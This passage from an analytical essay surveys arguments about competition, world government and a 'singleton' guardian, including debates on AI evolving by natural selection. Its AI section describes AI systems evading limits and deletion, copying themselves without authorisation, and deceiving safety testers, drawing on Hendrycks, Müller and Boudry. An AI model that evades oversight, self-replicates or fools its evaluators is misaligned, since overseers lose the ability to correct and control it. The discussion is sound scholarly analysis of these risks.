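War is another possible explanation, because the divided period was extremely violent. When an interviewer for The China Project raised this in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), Huang accepted the correlation but said that war creates only a demand for inventions, not the people and ideas to supply them. He plans to count military and civilian inventions separately, which would be a good test of this explanation.

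Huang also mentions a later period of division, from 907 to 960, which produced no burst of invention. He thinks this was because the period was short and Chinese thought had already become more uniform. He blames this uniformity largely on the civil service examination, which the Sui made systematic and later dynasties expanded. The examination drew ambitious men into a single career and trained them all to think the same way. It also seems to have made the empire more stable, since he finds that coups became much rarer.

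If he is right, the number of governments may matter less than whether people can make a career outside the official system. A guardian might be able to leave such careers open, but it would have a reason not to, because the uniformity discouraged rebels as well as, it seems, inventors.

### Inventive empires and stagnant rivals

Huang admits that the Song dynasty (960–1279) is the most awkward case for his argument. Under the Song, Chinese inventors developed movable type, gunpowder weapons and the compass for navigation. But the case is also awkward for those who disagree with him, because the Song shared the region with powerful northern states, paid some of them for peace, and lost northern China to one of them in 1127. It may be a better example of a large state with strong rivals than of an empire without any.

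Rivalry is not sufficient for rapid innovation. Europe had dozens of states for centuries while China was technologically ahead. Southeast Asia was also divided, but into many small, fragile states. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues note that many scholars attribute Europe's success to its medium-sized states in particular. That may be correct, but it makes the theory harder to test because few regions have had such states for long.

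Europe also had Atlantic trade, overseas colonies and a church independent of any one king, and Britain had easily accessible coal. Spain and Poland had as many rivals as Britain but did not industrialise first. Several explanations fit because there are only two main cases and they differ in so many ways. Rivalry probably did help Europe, but historians can't tell from the evidence how much, or whether the benefit was worth centuries of war, including the Thirty Years' War, which killed several million people.

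### Would a world government rot?

The economist Robin Hanson raises a more general worry that a world government, with no rivals, might decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he distinguishes systems that keep innovating, such as biospheres and competitive industries, from systems that tend to decay, such as organisms, firms, empires and large pieces of software. He does not claim to know which kind a world government would be, but he thinks the risk deserves more attention.

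Software is his clearest example. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, and each change makes the program's parts depend on one another in more ways. Later changes become harder because altering one part breaks others. Programmers can reorganise the code to make it flexible again, but they usually end up replacing the whole program. Legal systems also become more tangled with age, though rulers have occasionally simplified them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law.

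The analogy is suggestive, but Hanson himself cites evidence that old firms are no more likely to die than young ones, although they grow more slowly. The systems that decay in his list are also mostly single units, while those that keep improving are mostly populations of units that can replace one another. An industry can improve even if every firm in it decays, as long as new firms keep appearing. A world government would be a single unit with no others like it to take its place, so it would need some other source of renewal.

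The best data on whether states decay come from *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which applied survival analysis, a method for studying how the risk of death changes with age, to premodern states. The study covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk that a state would end rose during its first 200 years and then levelled off, whereas the risk of death in humans keeps rising, doubling about every six or seven years.

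This partly supports Hanson. The early rise is probably not a statistical illusion, because differences among states would tend to make the average risk fall over time. In an invented example, half of all states have a 1% chance of ending each year, the other half have a 0.2% chance, and neither chance changes with age. The average risk starts at 0.6%. After 200 years most of the fragile states have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is 0.33%. For the measured risk to rise, something must have been making individual states more vulnerable.

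The levelling off is ambiguous for the same reason. Old states may have stopped decaying, or they may have kept decaying while the weakest disappeared. According to the University of Exeter, some long-lived societies survived crises by reinventing themselves.

A more serious limitation of the data as a test of Hanson's idea is that these states had rivals. Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, says that droughts and other shocks are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. A conquering neighbour could be the same kind of trigger. A world government would have no neighbours, so it might last much longer than a kingdom while decaying, and people would have to live with the decay. Survival analysis would miss this because it measures when states end, not how well they work.

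In the later *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson argues that weak government used to leave much of life to competition, which weeded out customs that harmed the societies practising them. More competent government could let a society function with less competition, but its culture might then drift, with norms changing and nothing removing the harmful ones. He also sees hope, because a competent government could deliberately correct the drift.

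He expects some places to use competent government well and others badly, and thinks this variation would be useful in the long run, after a painful transition. But the benefit requires many separately governed places. If one competent government ran the whole world and chose badly, no better-run society would be left to replace it or to serve as an example.

### New ideas and failed institutions

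Rivalry among states has supplied new ideas and removed institutions that failed. It seems possible to get the new ideas without war. Within a single country, scientists compete for discoveries and firms for customers, and regions can try different policies. Huang's example is China's economic reforms after 1978. Chinese regions had similar industries and could compete with one another under one central government, whereas Soviet regions specialised in different products. Huang thinks this helps to explain why China's economy did so much better than the Soviet Union's.

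However, China also relied on outside institutions. Its scientists enjoyed academic freedom at universities abroad, and its technology companies used Hong Kong's legal and financial systems. A world government would have no outside institutions to rely on, so it would have to protect academic freedom and such legal and financial systems itself, even when they were inconvenient.

A single state can also allow some exit. An essay from the Cato Institute opposes world government because nobody could leave it, but concedes that such a government might abolish border controls, making it easier for people to escape a bad regional government. This fits Bostrom's view that a singleton could contain much diversity, but the diversity would last only as long as the singleton allowed it.

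Removing failed institutions is harder. Bankruptcy can remove a firm, and voters or a central government can replace a regional government. These methods don't require violence, but each depends on courts, elections or a higher authority that still works. When the highest authority has failed, conquest, rebellion or collapse has usually removed it. China's empire lasted until 1912 partly because new dynasties replaced failed ones, sometimes after millions of deaths.

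Rivals can occasionally help to remove a bad government peacefully. The Cato essay notes that the example of the West contributed to the fall of communism in eastern Europe. A world government would have no rivals, so its peaceful removal would depend entirely on its own safeguards, which would have to work for as long as the government lasted. The essay gives the example of a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. The chance of dictatorship within a century would be 63%, not the 37% given in the essay, which is the chance that democracy survives.

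## AI systems that evolve: new competitors or parts of a new individual

A world government would have no rival states, but a rival could still arise within the civilization it governed. Some biologists and AI researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) may begin to evolve by natural selection and compete with people for resources. A separate proposal is that people and AI could come to evolve as a single unit, as two microbes did when they formed the complex cell.

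### Natural selection without genes

Natural selection does not require genes or cells. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals vary, new individuals resemble the ones they came from, and some variants leave more copies than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy or imitate whichever are most successful.

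Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armed forces to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second system can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. Selection could also be quick. If an AI generation lasted an hour, about 220,000 AI generations would pass in one human generation of 25 years.

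The argument relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait, *z̄*, changes from one generation to the next:

Δ*z̄* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)] / *w̄*

Here *w* is the number of copies a system leaves, and *w̄* is the average number. The first term, a covariance, is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term accounts for differences between copies and their originals. Suppose that half of all AI systems evade the limits on what they may do, and that companies copy each of these three times and each of the others once. The covariance is 0.5 and *w̄* is 2, so the proportion of evasive systems rises from 50% to 75%. But if developers retrain a third of the evasive copies to respect the limits, the second term is −0.5 and the proportion stays at 50%.

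People can therefore oppose selection for selfishness by choosing what to copy and by changing the copies. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) base their reply to Hendrycks on this kind of human direction. They regard Lewontin's conditions as minimal, since even empires compete and grow without clearly reproducing. They think AI evolves more like domesticated dogs than like wild animals, as long as engineers direct the changes with some foresight. Breeders can select for docility, and companies have reasons to sell obedient products. They agree that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

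### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, draw much the same distinction but think AI is getting close to the dangerous side. In "breeder" settings, people decide which variants to copy. Programmers have bred software this way since the 1960s and now use the method to improve AI models and their prompts. In "ecosystem" settings, nobody chooses, and the variants best at persisting and spreading become common.

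Some evidence about digital ecosystems comes from Tierra, a simulation from more than 30 years ago in which small self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, some programs evolved into parasites, which skipped part of the copying process and took what they needed from their neighbours. The hosts evolved resistance, parasites of the parasites appeared, and cheats invaded groups of cooperators. Koonin's simulated protocells had similar parasites, so cheating does not seem to depend on the chemistry of life.

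AI systems could evolve much faster than living things. Developers can write what one AI system has learned into the next version, whereas a blacksmith's child does not inherit the muscles that the parent developed at work. Developers can also merge parts of different models. A language model might search for useful code and design an improvement, rather than relying on random mutation. Bacteria similarly pick up resistance genes from other species. Boudry and Friederich argue that so much sharing weakens natural selection because it mixes the lines of descent. But bacteria still evolve resistance despite sharing genes, so any weakening probably offers little protection.

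Such evolution would be hard to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape, whereas farmers select cows for milk, which does not help cows escape. Imperfect control also favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that 100 out of a million unauthorised AI copies can hide from a program that deletes 99.9% of the rest. After one sweep, the 100 hidden copies and about 1,000 ordinary ones remain. If these multiply back to a million in the same proportions, about 91,000 can hide, and after the next sweep the hidden copies outnumber the ordinary ones by about 100 to 1.

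For this reason, Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under central human control, which must be "absolute and complete" according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. People would have to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy or host itself, and would review the origins of the components that developers add to models. This resembles an animal's germ line, but no body or colony controls its parts perfectly. A superintelligent enforcer would not meet the demand, because the control has to be human.

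### Is AI still domesticated?

Boudry (2026) replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that AI is not on the verge of an ecosystem setting. He later condensed the essay into a letter to the journal PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. One of his opponents' main examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of AI agents and tests the new versions. Boudry seems right to point out that people are still the breeders here, because an agent's chance of leaving offspring depends largely on its scores in coding tests that people chose.

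He is less convincing about intelligence and control. He notes that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an AI agent may be able to write software and use other computers.

Müller and colleagues also worry about models that anyone can download, copy and modify, because some users will select for traits such as the ability to evade filters. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of independent breeders who produced today's dogs, and attributes any harm to human intentions. Boudry may be right, but a guardian would have to restrain harmful competition among people who use AI whether or not the AI was evolving blindly.

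If some AI did go feral, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones. This would resemble the mutual policing in a honeybee colony more than central control. The comparison with viruses is only partly reassuring, because Boudry and Friederich themselves say that most computer viruses have no source of variation. Boudry also observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct, but the honeybees that Cape workers parasitise survive because they have many colonies.

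In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge very complex systems only by how they behave in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still plausibly fail once in every 1,000 uses. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

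Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders managed for millennia without understanding what went on inside their animals. He also doubts that deception by AI is a sign of selfishness, because successfully deceiving people does not affect whether a deployed system leaves copies. This overlooks selection before deployment. If developers keep the versions that pass their safety tests, a version that fools the testers will leave more copies. Boudry notes that companies retrain models that appear deceptive, which falls under the second term of the Price equation, but they can correct only the deception they detect.

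The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues think the possible collapse of society justifies regulation now. Boudry objects that precaution can do harm, as when several countries suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused far more often. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI.

Szathmáry thinks evolving AI could be a new major transition, but an AI competitor would qualify only under his broader definition, which counts new kinds of inheritance. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) adds that current trends in AI, such as growing complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution on a smaller scale.

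### People and AI as one unit of selection

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Paul Rainey, who worked on the bacterial mats that reproduced through their cheaters, proposes a transition that would meet the narrower definition. He argues that people and AI could join as unlike partners if children inherited both. Parents already pass on their genes. If the law also required them to copy the contents of their personal AI to a device for each child, each person–AI pair would descend from an earlier pair and tend to resemble it. Pairs that worked well together could leave more descendant pairs, and selection would tend to make each partner more dependent on the other.

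In an experiment that Rainey reports, researchers mixed red and green strains of a bacterium in 60 small wells. Every two days they chose 30 mixtures and used two samples from each to start the next 60. When they chose at random, the green cells, which grew faster, took over within 35 rounds. When they chose the mixtures closest to an equal balance, both strains survived. Selection among partnerships can therefore protect the slower partner, which matters because AI systems can multiply far faster than people have children. But the researchers did the selecting themselves, and Rainey only predicts that the strains would evolve ways of staying together.

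Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing interdependence could lead humans and AI to merge into one. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises the early signs they see. AI already influences people's careers and choice of partner, and people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. In a merged individual, people might be responsible for reproduction and energy, and AI for handling information.

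The bacterium that became the mitochondrion came from a different lineage than its host, whereas people made AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, therefore asks whether a transition can start within a single lineage. He describes two precedents for new lineages that arise this way. Transmissible cancers escaped from the bodies that produced them, while the cheaters in the bacterial mats became part of the mats' life cycle. He then sets out three routes for people and AI.

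| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Could people and AI reproduce as one? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems coordinate human affairs | No, but they change through retraining | No |
| Independent AI lineages form partnerships with people | Yes | Yes, if the partners' reproduction becomes linked |
| Children inherit AI from their parents | Only as part of human inheritance | Yes |

The first route most resembles a machine guardian. Such a system could affect which people have the most children without becoming part of a larger individual.

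People who started a partnership with AI would not necessarily control it. In the complex cell, the host microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the mitochondrion lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position. Hochberg is less worried, noting that many transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. However, a stable whole can still harm its parts.

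Rainey's 2023 claim that such transitions are "imminently realizable" seems too strong. He writes that people and their gut microbes would evolve as one unit if people only ever got microbes from their mothers. AI is nearly the opposite, because millions of unrelated people use the same models and can switch to new ones at any time. Rainey also argues that AI is a better candidate for such a transition than a hammer because it learns and responds to its user. But the more an AI system changes during a person's life, the less a child's system will resemble the one the parents passed on.

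A company might be a more plausible carrier. Rainey suggests that if an AI system held a company's routines and training methods, someone could copy the system to a new site, recruit new staff and produce a daughter company much like the first. Competition could then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably. Those companies would tend to keep workers who complied with the AI, and the workers' own children would play no part in the process.

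### Telling a competitor from a partner

Growing dependence on AI is compatible with AI systems becoming either competitors or parts of a new individual. Partners come to depend on each other, but Hendrycks also expects some selfish systems to embed themselves in power grids and finance, which would make them hard to switch off.

To show that AI had become a competitor, researchers would need to find a lineage evolving outside human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether a system can copy itself, whether changes persist, what produces the changes, what selects among them, and what outside resources the system can access. They also want developers to record each system's ancestry. The most convincing evidence would be a trait that nobody chose, such as evading deletion, spreading because versions with it leave more copies.

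For pairs of people and AI systems to count as new individuals, children's AI systems would need to resemble their parents' systems more than strangers' systems, and some combinations of person and AI would need to leave more descendant pairs than others. The partners would also need to share a reproductive fate, so that an AI lineage usually ended when the family carrying it died out. Today's systems don't meet this last condition, because companies can keep copying them even if a family dies out.

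The safeguards differ too. Strict human control over AI reproduction could stop independent AI lineages from competing with people, but it would also prevent those lineages from becoming partners. It would not prevent a merger through inheritance, because parents would be copying the AI with permission. To prevent such a merger, people would need to remain free to replace or refuse the AI they inherited.

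## The proposed guardian: one authority over all of civilization

Strict human control over how AI systems reproduce would have to apply everywhere, because a country that relaxed it might pull ahead of the others. Nick Bostrom made a more general version of this argument two decades ago, concluding that if competition is set to eliminate most of what people value, only a singleton, a single authority over all of civilization, can stop it.

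### Why Bostrom thinks it would take a singleton

Bostrom (2004) begins *The Future of Human Evolution* by questioning the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has done so already. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers on the remaining planets would still see a long record of success in their past.

He then imagines that people can become "uploads", computer emulations of particular human brains. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double within days. Incomes would fall until most uploads earned barely enough to keep running, and small differences in efficiency would decide which survived. In one scenario, uploads hire specialised software to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make their decisions. Uploads that still do these things themselves lose out, and the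 result could be a highly sophisticated economy with no conscious beings in it. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work, because music, jokes and friendship earn them nothing.

Bostrom doubts that humour and dancing would survive as displays that, like a peacock's tail, advertise qualities that are hard to fake. Many displays in nature attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need. Auditors could also inspect an upload directly instead of relying on displays.

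Bostrom claims that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either scenario, not that either will happen. In the rest of his argument, he considers what people could do if competition did lead to one of them. He calls the agents worth protecting "eudaemonic", meaning that they are conscious and do some things for their own sake.

One response would be to prevent any other kind of agent from arising. Error-checking could make copies of uploads exact, but new kinds of agent would still emerge as the uploads learned, matured and combined their abilities in new ways. Preventing that might require society to ban experimentation. Some people alive today would also willingly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead, so the competitors already exist. Bostrom therefore calls prevention a "non-starter", although he thinks laws against building powerful AI with hostile goals could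 help.

The alternative is to change what competition rewards. Bostrom would tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic ways of life, which would be less wasteful than a ban. He doesn't trust a free market to protect these ways of life, even if many people would pay to protect them. More productive competitors might rob eudaemonic agents or buy favourable laws, and values could drift over generations. People who wanted such lives to exist in the distant future would also be tempted to leave the expense to others.

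The last step of the argument is that one country could not keep this policy up alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally rich powers grow at 10% a year until one adopts Bostrom's taxes and slows to 8%. 100 years later it has about 14% of their combined wealth, and after 250 years about 1%. Its rival may conquer it, or it may abandon the taxes long before then. In Bostrom's words, selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level". A singleton could keep the taxes because it would have no rivals.

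Competition among states would tend to remove Bostrom's policy, because the policy protects activities that, by assumption, make a society less productive. In Frank's biological model, by contrast, policing spread because policed groups produced more than their rivals.

### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Many kinds of order would qualify, and they differ greatly in who would enforce them.

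| Form of singleton | Who enforces its rules | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic world republic | Officials who answer to voters | A democratic state |
| World dictatorship | The ruler's police and army | An autocratic state |
| Superintelligent machine | The machine | None |
| Stable alliance of leading powers | The strongest members | Frank's groups in which the rich do most of the policing |
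| Moral code whose followers favour one another | Everyone who follows it | Honeybee workers |
| Values that everyone comes to share | Little enforcement needed | Cells in a clone |

A singleton could leave people to run their own daily lives. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine might work almost unnoticed, guaranteeing security and little else. For a civilization spread across space, he proposes giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on to any offspring, so that colonists would carry the control within them as cells carry genes.

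This broad definition makes it easier to claim that only a singleton would work. If rival powers agreed on common rules and enforced them reliably enough, Bostrom would count the agreement as a singleton. His argument therefore supports some form of worldwide coordination much more strongly than a world government.

### Traps, taxes and superorganisms

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014) popularised a similar argument in *Meditations on Moloch*. He describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors must sacrifice something they value or lose to others who do. In one example, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste reduces every farm's income by $1, so none makes a profit. If they all install filters that cost $300 a month, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches off the filter earns $999 while the others earn $699. Others follow, until no farm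 makes a profit.

Alexander also uses the example of cancer, in which a cell that puts its resources into copying itself does well until the body dies. He hopes for a "Gardener", a superintelligence that would protect human values from such competition. Like Bostrom, he thinks a single well-ordered society would lose to less restrained outsiders. Cancer illustrates the problem well but gives little support to his solution, because bodies usually suppress it for decades without a gardener, through defences inside each cell and policing by many other cells.

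Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are entirely selfish. It argues that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. That may be true where decent people can punish the rest, but not if the few who are completely selfish can outgrow everyone else.

The fish farmer pollutes because the other farmers bear nearly all the harm. John Stewart, a writer on evolution, thinks the remedy is "consequence-capture", which means making agents experience enough of the good and bad effects of what they do. If the farmer had to pay for the $999 of harm to the others, switching off a $300 filter would lose money. In *Evolution's Arrow*, Stewart (2000) applies this to nations, proposing a global authority that would make them pay for the pollution and wars they cause and reward them for contributing to joint projects. He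 argues that nations can't do this separately, because firms move away from countries with high taxes, high wages or strict environmental rules.

Stewart predicted that global markets would dismantle the welfare state, and that the resulting misery would make global governance inevitable. So far the first prediction looks wrong, because rich countries on average spend a larger share of their income on social programmes than they did in 2000. Competition among states may be too weak to eliminate expensive institutions, or some of them may make a country more productive. Either possibility would also weaken the last step of Bostrom's argument.

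In *Evolutionary Possibilities*, Stewart (2017) acknowledges that his proposal would weaken a check on those who govern. In his account of earlier transitions, competition between wholes constrained their "managers", because badly managed wholes died out. This pressure is already weak with fewer than 200 countries, and it would be weakest in a single planetary society. He wants to replace it with internal constraints on those who govern, of which Magna Carta and elections were early examples. He considers elections inadequate, comparing them to a market in which shoppers must choose collectively, once every four years, between two or three fixed packages of everything they will need.

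Stewart's solution is a hierarchy in which each level of government constrains the one below, with a constitution at the top. But a constitution restrains the highest officials only if someone can enforce it against them. Stewart also exaggerates when he says the biological precedents align interests completely. Meiotic drivers and cancers persist even though organisms have competed for hundreds of millions of years.

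Peter Corning, who studies complex systems, is less confident that a transition is coming but thinks humanity needs one. In *The Next Major Transition*, Corning (2019) cites three conditions that the biologists Toby Kiers and Stuart West found in earlier transitions: aligned interests, mutual dependence and effective ways to limit cheating. He thinks humanity is "not even close" to meeting all three. He wants to build "the ultimate superorganism" in response to climate change and the loss of soil and fresh water, and would base it on a guarantee of everyone's basic needs, rewards for merit and a duty to contribute. In *Unite or Die*, he asks, as Plato did, who would "control the controllers", and favours global governance under the rule of law with a stronger United Nations.

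Corning gives good reasons for more cooperation, but earlier transitions happened because joining left more descendants at each step than staying apart, not because the parts would otherwise have perished. People, unlike cells, can plan ahead, so a shared danger might persuade them to unite. Even then, each country would need some assurance that the others would do the same.

### A police force of copies

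Most proposed guardians would have to unite people who are not close relatives. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes the exception, a "superorganism" whose parts would be copies of the same mind. It is a group of related brain emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

A company could save an emulation when it is rested and alert, then run a fresh copy for each short job and delete that copy afterwards. Every job would get a worker at its best. An emulation might accept this if it believed that it would survive in the other copies. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Emulations that resisted deletion would be less productive, and in an unregulated market the superorganisms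 could undercut them on price until none were left.

The same method could produce loyal officials. A government could test one saved emulation exhaustively, run billions of copies, and replace each copy before experience changed its values. In biological terms, the copies would have relatedness close to 1, and each restart would be a bottleneck that removed new mutations. The copies could staff an army and a police force, with perhaps one officer for every other resident. Shulman thinks such a force could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but also maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

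Being nearly identical would unite the guardian's officers only with one another, because the people they police would not be copies of them. It would also be a weakness, because a trick that fooled one officer would probably fool them all.

Superorganisms could also make war more likely before any singleton existed. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could soon replace the lost copies, so it might be willing to strike.

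### A world government that nobody planned

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people, might concentrate power even without emulated brains. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build AGI could become a world government by default. The project would decide whose instructions its AI followed. If the AI improved itself very quickly, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop them building rival systems.

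Forethought considers this plausible, but nobody knows how fast or concentrated such progress would be. A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government could take control of it first. Other countries might also demand access to the AI by threatening war or withholding the parts needed to make computer chips.

Because of this possibility, Forethought tentatively favours a project run by several democratic governments under a temporary agreement that they would later renegotiate. If one government became authoritarian, the others could resist it. Each would have a fixed share of the votes, so no country could take over by creating vast numbers of digital citizens. Rather like the fair lottery of meiosis, fixed shares would remove the reward for multiplying faster than one's partners. Forethought admits that the shares could eventually become very disproportionate.

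The time limit may be harder to enforce. A coalition that had gained decisive power could keep it, and no outsider could make it step down. Countries left out would foresee this, and might steal the AI or attack the project to prevent it. Forethought therefore wants them to receive large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. But these guarantees are hard to make credible when nobody could force the coalition to honor them.

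### When the guardian is the danger

Bostrom lists the safeguards that a bad singleton would remove. A badly run state may lose ground to competitors or be invaded. Some of its people may leave, foreign technology may reach it, and more successful societies may inspire a revolution. He answers that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. This is sensible, but it relies on the singleton being good, and therefore least in need of correction. A bad singleton would have every reason to suppress societies that made it look bad.

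Stagnation might even help a bad singleton survive. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that a world dictatorship could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its rulers would find it easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes threatened them.

Robin Hanson had worried that a world government might rot, but more recently he described the danger of one that works well. *Beware Competent World Govt* considers a world run by "futarchy", a system he invented in which voters choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If such a government aimed to last as long as possible and keep residents happy, it might be very good at blocking rivals while the population shrank "comfortably toward extinction". A guardian concerned only with dangerous actors and rivalries could miss this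 kind of decline, because it involves no attack. Hanson thinks futarchy could be what civilization needs if it had a long-term goal that ruled out collapse.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel questions whether any future could stay free of reproductive competition. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that a single lineage of self-copying AI, growing exponentially, would be enough to restart it. Expansion into space would not provide enough room. A civilization spreading at constant speed in all directions would occupy a thousand times as much volume in its 10,000th year as in its 1,000th. A population that doubled every century would grow more than a trillion trillionfold over the same period.

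If Schwitzgebel is right, the guardian's job is harder but more necessary. He shows that other societies could not safely ignore the lineage, but not that a singleton would be unable to stop it. A singleton would have to control copying wherever people or machines could live, because a single escape might be enough for the lineage to spread. Schwitzgebel is also less worried than Bostrom about what competition would produce. He thinks it could favour artistic taste, loyalty or benevolence, and would give powerful beings something difficult to strive for.

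### Alternatives to a central authority

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Assadi identifies three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

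He assumes that an evolutionary future is unavoidable if all three are absent. Its probability is then at least

*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defence, given neither)

Someone who put these at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance, leaving aside the chance that people go extinct or lose control to AI first. The probabilities are guesses, but under the formula, anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident about at least one of the three.

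A strong defence would avoid Bostrom's last step, because a society could grow slowly without fear of conquest. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamans, kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't reach them. The distances of space might someday provide similar protection. Bostrom would reply that if more competitive societies took all the unclaimed resources, eudaemonic life would survive but lose most of what it could have had. Defence also wouldn't suppress competition inside each society.

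Coordination can work without a central enforcer, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, showed in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. The fishers watched one another and enforced the rules themselves, much as honeybee workers do.

Stewart warns that mutual enforcement can be just as restrictive as rule from above. Where every member enforces the same customs, neighbours may treat an innovator as a cheater. He also thinks rulers took over much of the enforcement because shared norms became too unreliable as human societies grew. Insects show the opposite pattern, with queens policing small colonies and workers policing large ones, so size alone doesn't determine which system is better. A central authority can change the rules more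 quickly, but if it becomes corrupt, so does the whole system. With many enforcers, the honest ones can still restrain a corrupt one.

Countries are few enough to watch one another, and they have sometimes cooperated well, as when they phased out chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer. But a cheater in Alanya gained only some extra fish, whereas a country that secretly built a decisive weapon might never face punishment. Countries also struggle to make promises that bind them later. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. Giving it 60% of the territory would spare both the war, but the first country could then use its gains to demand more.

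Assadi suggests that countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build "treaty bots" to enforce it. Shulman's copied minds could serve as inspectors. Each side would contribute copies to a joint team, and any member could warn the world of a violation. Regularly restoring the copies to an earlier state would stop them from carrying military secrets home. Such teams could help countries enforce treaties on one another worldwide, and Shulman thinks the result could be a singleton if enough countries joined.

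Both ideas require rivals to trust machines they have built together. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers tried to hide a flaw in software meant to check whether objects submitted for dismantling were real nuclear warheads. The winning program looked sound, but it could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, which would have let a country keep weapons it claimed to have destroyed.

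## One planet, one group: a guardian without rivals

If countries did learn to trust machines they had built together, and used them to create a guardian, the guardian would be the only whole of its kind. Bodies are good at suppressing cancer because, over millions of generations, animals that did it badly left fewer descendants. A worldwide guardian would not have gone through that kind of selection.

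Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) make a similar argument about the environment in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*. (The Anthropocene is the period in which human activity has transformed the whole planet.) Waring and Wood think culture is driving an unfinished human transition, and Szathmáry helped create the theory of major transitions. They conclude that selection among societies can't produce institutions that can look after the planet, because that would require many planet-sized societies competing with each other.

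### Why selection needs more than one planet

The argument combines four observations.

1. In the very long run, human societies have evolved mainly through competition among groups with different cultures. Gangs of lobster fishers in Maine, for example, seem to have become more cooperative internally because they competed fiercely with one another.
2. Looking after a planet requires laws, technology and institutions that work worldwide.
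3. Rules for managing a resource tend to appear only after a society has grown to the scale of that resource. Fines for pollution, for instance, are more common within nations than between them.
4. When many groups share one environment, selection favours those that are best at competing for its resources and extracting them.

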